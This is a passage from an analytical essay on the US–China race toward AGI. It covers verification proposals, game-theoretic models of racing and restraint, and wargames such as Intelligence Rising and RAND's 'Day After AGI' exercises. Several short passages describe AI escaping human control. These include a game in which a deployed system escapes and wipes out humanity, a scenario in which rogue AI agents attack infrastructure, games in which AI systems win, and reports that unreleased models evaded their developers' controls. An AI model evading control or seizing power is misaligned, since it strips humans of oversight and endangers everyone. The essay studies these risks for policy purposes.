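A binding limit could do more, if each side could check that the other was obeying it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspection is easiest when military technology looks different from civilian technology and is separate from the rest of the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI has neither advantage, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and uses that both sides want to hide. Even if both governments wanted a limit, they might refuse the inspections.

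Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead, and compare it with rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments could create a similar difference in AI by requiring armed forces to use special hardware, separate networks and systems with a hidden digital mark.

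The leading countries and companies would enforce these standards as an "AI cartel" and deny military AI to outsiders who ignored them. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

An army could still secretly use an unmarked civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe concede that their cartel would work only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings little advantage, and reaching AGI first does not let a country eliminate its rivals. Governments that fear a decisive strategic advantage doubt that these conditions hold. The cartel could reduce ordinary military suspicion, but it would be least likely to survive when fear of a decisive advantage was strongest.

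Compute is easier to check than software, at least in large amounts. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show its buildings and power lines. But a site with 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts and could look like an ordinary factory. Sales records help to detect such sites, though the alleged smuggling of Supermicro servers to China suggests that even American officials can lose track of chips.

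From outside, a data centre used to train a new model can look much like one used to answer customers' questions. AI agents doing AI research are even harder to identify, because they use chips in much the same way as agents doing other office work. An inspector could therefore count every chip correctly and still miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a technical way to check how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later give an account of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the records. Inspectors could then see fewer of the developer's secrets, but the chips would need trustworthy recording software, and inspectors would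 need to know about nearly all the chips.

In 2026, experts said verification tools still needed development. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy that calls for better visibility into compute and for technology to verify possible agreements. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends faster work on verification between parties that distrust each other. The two governments could have used existing methods to verify compliance with a limit on giant data centres, but not with a ban on using AI to improve AI.

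Even an ambitious plan for inspections may rely on threats. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes AI research public and adopts a verification plan. Countries also deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the deal could lose its chips. Inspections would make false alarms less likely, but countries would still comply partly out of fear.

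### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks a long delay could make matters worse, because the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close a rival is. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the superpowers. Faster progress would shorten this period, if governments could follow it through published tests, disclosures about models and signs such as electricity use.

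Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders understand each other. Before a blockade, for example, they could use it to simulate the other side's response and the economic damage. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She proposes that governments and companies keep their own systems, rather than adopt a single global one, and voluntarily share some methods for testing them. She accepts that errors could lead to escalation, so she wants armed forces to test the systems early and plan for failures.

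Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that haste would make such systems less trustworthy. He writes that by 2025 outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. A government that won a hurried race could end up relying on an AI adviser that nobody had tested properly.

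The theory of preventive war supports Brundage's view, because it holds that sudden, large shifts in power are the most dangerous. Kreps's approach would shorten the period of fear but might make it more intense. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less to gain from hurrying.

Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, though openness has risks too. In 1961 American satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared, which calmed Washington. But American officials then publicly announced American superiority, and some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year. If American companies revealed how good their unreleased models were, Chinese leaders might discover that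 they were further behind than they had thought.

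## What do game-theoretic models of the race predict?

Whether speed or openness would make the race safer depends on how each government reacts to the other. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where each side's result depends on what the other does. Researchers usually start with a payoff table, which lists what each side would get from every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had.

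### Careful or fast development

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two countries choosing how to develop AGI. Each can follow a baseline course or an accelerated one, which is faster because it neglects safety. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The winner receives *A*, and the loser receives *B*, the value of adopting AGI that someone else has built. If both choose the same course, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than 50%.

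If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs also fall by *c* when AGI arrives. This loss covers dangers that haste makes worse, including misuse of AI to build weapons, war between great powers and loss of human control over AI. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger, since earlier arms races already threatened countries with defeat and war. A decisive advantage might let one country dominate the others, but an AI that escaped control might dominate them all, including the country that built it. A government that takes this danger seriously has a selfish reason to want both sides to be careful.

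Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of winning. If both are careful, each can expect (10 + 4)/2 = 7. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − *c* = 8.8 − *c*, and its careful rival can expect 5.2 − *c*. In the table, the American payoff comes first.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 7, 7 | 5.2 − *c*, 8.8 − *c* |
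| **United States: accelerated** | 8.8 − *c*, 5.2 − *c* | 7 − *c*, 7 − *c* |

If China is careful, the United States gains by accelerating as long as 8.8 − *c* is more than 7, or *c* is below 1.8. If China accelerates, the United States does better by accelerating too, because 7 − *c* is more than 5.2 − *c* whatever the value of *c*. When *c* is below 1.8, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race even though both would prefer that neither did. In general, this threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra amount a country can expect from accelerating alone, before subtracting *c*.

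Above 1.8 there are two equilibria, one in which both countries are careful and one in which both race. Both countries prefer the careful one, but neither wants to be careful alone. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

The table also shows how much trust each side needs. If the American government thinks there is a probability *t* that China will be careful, it should be careful too when *t* is greater than 1.8/*c*. That threshold is 60% when *c* is 3 and 10% when *c* is 18. Restraint requires less trust when the danger is worse, but it always requires some.

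### Who causes the disaster?

In this model, restraint can never be the best reply to a racing rival, because Abraham and colleagues subtract *c* from both countries' payoffs whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. Yet they also describe AGI developed carefully as less risky, so it would be natural to subtract *c* only when an accelerated project wins.

With that change, a country that accelerates alone expects 8.8 − 0.8*c*, and its careful rival expects 5.2 − 0.8*c*. The other two results stay the same. Accelerating against a careful rival now pays only if *c* is below 2.25, and accelerating against a racing rival pays only if *c* is below 9. The example therefore has three ranges:

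- Below 2.25, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 2.25 and 9, restraint holds only if each country trusts the other enough.
- Above 9, each country should be careful whatever its rival does.

Restraint can now be worthwhile against a racing rival because a careful country has a 20% chance of winning and, if it wins, prevents the disaster. The change suits a danger from the first AGI itself, such as loss of control. The RAND rule fits when the danger comes from the race, such as a war that breaks out because both sides are rushing, or when the loser goes on to finish its own unsafe AGI.

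*c* is easiest to understand as an expected loss. If acceleration adds a 10% chance of a disaster, a *c* of 9 means the disaster would be worth −90, on a scale where winning is worth 10. A government that thought defeat would mean its own destruction might not consider disaster so much worse than defeat.

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, though they note that China may care more about adopting AI than about building the best models. In the original version of the example, suppose China would get 8 from coming second, while the United States would get 4. China's threshold falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the American one stays at 1.8. If *c* is 1, China would hold back if it expected the United States to do the same. But the United States would accelerate whatever China did, and that would lead China to accelerate too, so one country's fear of losing is enough to make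 both race.

### What if the countries can react?

In the second half of the RAND report, the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI. The chance that no one builds it in a given round is *p*. Until then, the countries gain from ordinary progress in AI by an amount that depends on their choices.

Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country sticks to one course until the end. Restraint is then easier if careful development earns more in each round than accelerating alone. With *c* at 1 in the original example, a country would gain 0.8 by racing against a careful rival. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an extra 0.09 or so per round from careful development would cancel that gain, because it adds up over many rounds. But better models usually attract more customers and investors, so accelerating may earn more in each round, in which case a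 long wait makes restraint harder.

They then let the countries react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival. If both courses earn the same in the meantime, restraint holds when

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.8(1 − *p*). If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint requires a *c* of only 0.18, a tenth of what it required when the countries chose once. The threshold is lower because a country that cheats gets one round's head start and then loses the benefits of a careful race. At a 50% chance per round, the threshold rises to 0.9. Restraint should therefore become harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

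A round lasts as long as a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. If that takes a year, the relevant number is the chance of AGI within a year. Better inspection would shorten the round and so could make restraint stable, even if neither government became friendlier.

### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In the RAND model, a high enough shared cost at least makes restraint possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that is already under way. Two countries are about to deploy AGI, and whoever does so first takes nearly the whole prize, *V*. Deploying costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. If the loser gets nothing, the two payoffs are

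Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 80%, *I* is 1 and *D* is 50. Each country would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but the leader can expect to benefit only if it is worth more than 13.75. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries rush to deploy something that they expect to leave them worse off. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 26.25 without changing the lower one, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

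Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch nuclear missiles survives as long as its rival doesn't either, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting gives no protection because the rival will deploy anyway.

The same cancellation appears in the right-hand column of the RAND table, where the United States compares 7 − *c* with 5.2 − *c*. The two models differ mainly in what each country expects of the other. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, while Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens if the rival holds back. Tan's calculation also compares leading and following at a single moment, so it leaves out what both countries would gain by waiting together while researchers made AGI safer. It describes governments that have already given up on restraint, so it is weak evidence that governments must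 abandon it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a different model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

Fear of disaster can speed up a race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose American officials think an American AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and a Chinese one a 70% chance. If the loss from a disaster, *D*, is 50, this belief adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the value of going first, and a larger *D* adds more. If Chinese officials believed the reverse, both sides would hurry for the sake of safety. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

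Tan suggests making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm, and sharing the prize. Domestic courts could hold companies liable, but no court could do the same to the American or Chinese government. Sharing the prize works because the loser has less to fear, but in the example the suicide region disappears only when the loser gets about 48% of it. Aschenbrenner's plan, which promises to share some of the peaceful benefits, would probably fall well short of that.

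### When would a country pause by itself?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. Two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. *W* is therefore the difference in value between a safe victory and a safe defeat. Unlike *c* in the RAND model, *C* is the harm from a catastrophe before multiplying by its probability.

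If the states are equally capable and defeat is worth nothing, the formulas give two thresholds. Below a *C* of about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The amended RAND example follows the same pattern because there, too, the danger depends on how careful the winner was. When Roussel and colleagues make defeat less painful by lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

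These figures also depend on σ, which is 0.1 here. At 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the model, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues report that a higher σ favours a pause, which is reasonable because a state gains less by racing when luck matters more. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so someone always builds it. The result therefore gives no information about a world in which superintelligence may be impossible.

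Suppose one state in the model is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader's best choice is to pause, whatever its rival does. If the leader pauses, the rival has a 12% chance of winning if it also pauses and a 38% chance if it races, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". It would be a problem for those who want the United States to build a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety, because American caution would give China its best opportunity to catch up.

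The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, the AI safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence is mostly about Western experts and voters, and the American plan of July 2025 moved the other way by calling for dominance. Two of the team's seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

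### How far would developers cut safety?

Countries can choose among degrees of safety, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting each team choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* stands for enmity. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

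The calculation is simplest if no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team enjoys its own success instead of watching a rival's. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and those wins are now riskier, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

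*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter rivals, with *e* at 1 and μ at 1, would choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. If skill mattered twice as much, they would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more, which makes the race more dangerous. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
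|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting corners on safety. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. Wherever there is any danger, less enmity between teams reduces it. Adding teams usually increases it, which is a reason to treat the race as more than a contest between two governments. Even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other, competition among American companies could lead them to neglect safety.

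This result about information, which seems to count against calls for openness, depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the weaker side sometimes wins. In this model, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race safer than letting each side know only its own, except when a small lead in performance nearly settles who wins. The case for openness is therefore weakest if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to whoever is slightly ahead.

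Secrecy also makes it harder to keep a promise to slow down, according to Fudenberg and Koh's model. A country that cannot see how far its rival has come may suspect it of cheating. The models therefore support letting inspectors check that both sides are keeping to an agreed pace, but their support for publishing the exact capabilities of each side's best AI system is less clear.

### The dangerous country may be the one behind

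*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two rival states that learn over time how to make a risky technology more powerful and safer. At each step, a state can use the technology it has or wait until it understands it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because it has little other chance of winning. It becomes more careful once it draws level, since it can then compete with a safer version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar tendency in people who played a simple race game.

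China now trails the United States by months, which probably makes it capable enough to be tempted to deploy a risky system that might win the race. If the two governments are hostile enough, an American lead of this size could be more dangerous than either a tie or a lead so long that China stopped trying. This depends on China having such a system to deploy, and it has not released one so far.

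Safety research can also backfire in the GovAI model. Suppose two states use a weak system with a 5% risk of disaster and avoid a stronger one because its risk is 30%. If engineers cut that risk to 15%, both states may switch to the stronger system, tripling the risk they face. Cutting it further, to 3%, would leave everyone safer than at the start. It therefore matters which systems a safety measure will encourage states to use, but this is a poor argument against safety research in general, because states already determined to use the strongest system become safer with every improvement.

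*The IAEA Solution*, a related GovAI model, proposes a way to escape the race through a deal like the nuclear non-proliferation bargain. The lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can be self-enforcing because either side can stop cooperating if the other cheats. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

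### Sabotage and "wonder weapons"

In all these models, countries affect each other mainly through how fast or how carefully they build. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), also at RAND, adds the option of attacking a rival's progress. The paper first has the United States and China each make a single choice between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

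In Root's first game, the countries attack each other's AI projects only if each gains from sabotage even when its rival does nothing to provoke it. That is plausible if each cares mostly about its relative position and expects little punishment. If sabotage might start a war, or the two economies depend on each other enough, the payoffs change and this equilibrium may disappear. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction hope instead that the expectation of sabotage will deter each country from provoking it.

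Root then adds "wonder weapons", powerful new arms that could follow a breakthrough in AGI, as well as repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the contest less stable. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help, because countries in their model restrain each other by threatening to race in later rounds. But that threat deters little if a wonder weapon or a successful first strike could leave the victim unable to respond. The preventive war calculation rests on a similar fear of what a stronger rival will do.

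Shared danger can give the two countries a reason to cooperate in this model too. When Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, both countries may gain from working together to keep AGI from spreading. This cooperation is narrower than a pause, since Washington and Beijing could work together to keep dangerous models away from terrorists while still racing each other.

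### Which inputs can anyone measure?

The value of winning matters most in these models, but it is very hard to measure in advance because nobody has observed what AGI does for a country that gets it first. A large gap between *A* and *B* encourages racing in the RAND model, as does a high *W* in Roussel and colleagues' model and a winner-takes-all prize in Tan's. But governments can affect the gap. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive even a large lead, the loser would keep its independence and *B* would not be as low as many strategists fear. In the original RAND example, raising *B* from 4 to 8 lowers the cost at which restraint becomes possible from 1.8 to 0.6.

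The shared cost is no easier to measure. Surveys record researchers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, but there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Reports from inside American companies suggest that some unreleased models have evaded their developers' controls. Tests can detect this in a particular model, but they cannot show how often a much more capable system would do it or how bad the result would be. A government's own estimate matters more than researchers' estimates for predicting what it will do, but neither Washington nor Beijing has published one. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year is equally uncertain.

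Researchers can count the leading developers and estimate the gap between released models, which is four to nine months for the United States and China. But even a perfect measurement of that gap would not be enough to calculate *x*, the chance that a careful country wins against one that accelerates, because *x* also depends on how much careful development slows a country down.

The delay from safety testing may be the easiest missing number to find, because developers already know how long their tests take and governments could require them to report it. If thorough testing took three months and the American lead were seven months, the United States could test thoroughly and still expect to finish first, so it would gain little by cutting corners. If its chance of winning were 90% with care and 95% with haste, the gain from haste in the RAND example would be 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and a *c* above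 0.3 would make American restraint worthwhile against a careful China. If testing took two years, the same lead would offer almost no protection.

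## What happens in exercises that play out the race?

Strategic exercises put people in the roles of governments and companies. The players judge what winning is worth, so the exercises don't need the numbers that formal models do. In a tabletop exercise, players discuss a scenario and choose their moves, and a facilitator tells them what happens next.

Such exercises can reveal options that planners have overlooked and moments when people escalate. They also let researchers watch deterrence succeed, which is hard in real life because when a threat works, there is no attack to observe. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes how an observer could see a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change course. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks adds that players' reasons are as valuable as their decisions, so organisers should ask players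 about their reasons afterwards.

No exercise can show how likely a war is. If players went to war in ten games out of 40, that would not mean the real risk was 25%, because the organisers chose the starting point and often the odds as well. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also warn that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that games put more pressure on players to act than real life does.

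### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 runs of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice, as the teams advance towards AGI or an equally powerful set of AI services.

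In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from winning the race. Some attacks were cyber operations, but players also used armed forces and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. The danger was greatest when the leader seemed about to deploy its system and no agreement protected the loser's independence. Chinese teams also sometimes attacked because two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety.

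The facilitators became much more worried about war as they ran the games. They now think an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical, but they have no ready answer to the commitment problem, which is the question of what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement.

In many games, players stole model weights or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end. Late in the game, one side frequently led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a single theft could change which side was ahead. The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, possibly because teams could do it in secret.

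In about a third of the more recent games, competition for compute led China to invade Taiwan and seize TSMC's factories. The loss set American companies back, and the seizure sometimes helped China if it could restart production. But losing Taiwan's chips only slowed AI development, and generally did not decide the game. China might gain less from a real invasion, since the factories depend on foreign suppliers.

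Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build AGI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and could make cheating easier if the players had put little effort into verification. At least one party usually cheated. Cooperation worked best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections.

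Pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought this might be less realistic. No team with a system ready ever delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Often several teams finished on the last turn, and the facilitator rolled separately for each system's safety. If two systems each had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, both would be safe only 64% of the time.

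This evidence has serious weaknesses. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and mostly report that something happened "often", without giving a count. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are worried about AI.

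Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online, so the players were not mostly American. But many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Teams in Chinese roles were at least as careful about safety as those in American roles and usually more consistent, which is better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of how the Chinese government would behave.

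TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later run of the exercise, held in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team spent anything on safety in one turn, he told the players that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time. One team eventually deployed a system it was unsure about, which escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

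The players in Paris chose to race, but the rules and the moderator determined the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the game, told TIME he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The game may convey this well, but its usual ending is poor evidence about the future.

### American officials and a rogue AI

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" simulations, though it has published results from only a few. Players act as the president's senior security advisers at a two-hour meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held in 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts. One group of 11 consisted entirely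 of officials.

The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to secure networks and stop the system from spreading.

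The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players badly wanted a faster way to identify attackers. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They favoured more aggressive responses because they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

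A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and that a private channel to Beijing should already exist. But players also wanted ways to deter China from taking advantage of the crisis. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 could serve as the private channel the players wanted. In a real crisis, a government might spend that first week preparing for war with China before learning that it needed China's help.

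*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

Players who believed that reaching AGI first would give a country an advantage favoured more aggressive responses, and seriously considered some measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All the players had received the same scenario, so much of the disagreement came from what they already believed about AGI, as Karl Mueller would expect.

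In both scenarios every player advised the American president, so the exercises could not show how a Chinese team would have responded. Two Moonshots also assumed a Chinese crash programme, for which there is no public evidence. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing supporters of research on AI risk, are among the donors who funded the RAND centre's work, though Smith and colleagues state that donors have no influence over the findings.

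Players in European exercises, like Americans, have struggled to cooperate quickly. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which players needed international cooperation but negotiated too slowly for the crisis. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share.

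Serving officials have played similar games. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a series of exercises to prepare for AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and played American and Chinese strategies against each other, but the details are classified.

In July 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

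CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which China attacked ports and transport mainly to gain time. Even three days of disruption could matter if Washington spent them working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. As in Robot Insurgency, the Americans had to choose a response before they understood what was happening.

### When China considers American dominance unacceptable

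The AI Futures Project runs tabletop games in which one player represents the AI systems, whose goals may be helpful, dangerous or a mixture. In one game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about losing control of AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and humans won easily. In another game, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities and found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, but the AI systems won easily.

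One player said China had too little leverage to bring about a pause. The United States had more compute and more international influence, and even Brazil was afraid to support the Chinese proposal. China could make its own AI safer but had nothing to offer an American government and a leading laboratory that did not care about the risk of an AI takeover. In the game where Washington proposed the pause, China's alternative was to lose the race, so nearly any deal that gave it a share of the future looked attractive.

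This gives only limited support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's expectation that China would accept American terms once it was clearly losing, because in that game the United States was offering to stop, which is much easier to accept than American supremacy. "Optimal China" also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of the organisers thought China might have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more aggressively. These were single games with different starting conditions, so they can suggest a strategy but not test it.

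At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan more important, because new chips formed a larger share of the total. If the world has a stock of chips equal to two years of production, one month's output is about 4% of the stock. If missiles destroy three-quarters of that stock, the same output is about 17% of what remains. American companies could therefore rely on their existing chips during a war over Taiwan only if their data centres survived.

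### Which results recur?

Cooperation came more easily in these games when players started early or already faced a common enemy. In Intelligence Rising, agreements made in a rush near the end tended to collapse. The European players also ran out of time, and "Optimal China" gave Beijing little time to negotiate. The American advisers in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help once they knew an AI system was attacking everyone, but they had not built the channel they needed to get it.

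Players escalated mostly when they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage or when they could not tell who had attacked them. Theft and sabotage also recurred, as they did in the exercises David Abecassis described. These results support one another less than independent experiments would, because many of the designers believe that powerful AI is coming soon and could be disastrous, and they built those assumptions into the games. Players who want an interesting game also have little reason to do nothing.

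Players also risk nothing by starting a war. A participant in Intelligence Rising recalled that invading the United States had seemed like a fantasy until it happened in the game. Real leaders would have to think about their own survival and millions of deaths. But they might be more frightened than any player, and fear can also lead to war.

The lack of Chinese players may distort the results even more. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a crisis simulation from the 2010s, unrelated to AI, that did include them. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to attack.

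Americans playing the Chinese side might well have understood the gesture as the other Americans intended. Similar misunderstandings seem likely in AI. If the United States moved its data centres out of range of Chinese missiles, American players might see the move as defensive and Chinese players as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Experiments on facing an AI-equipped rival

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one belief by changing only what players know. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment from early 2023 in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security faced a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had built AI into its security agencies and armed forces. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which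 the researchers had planned in advance.

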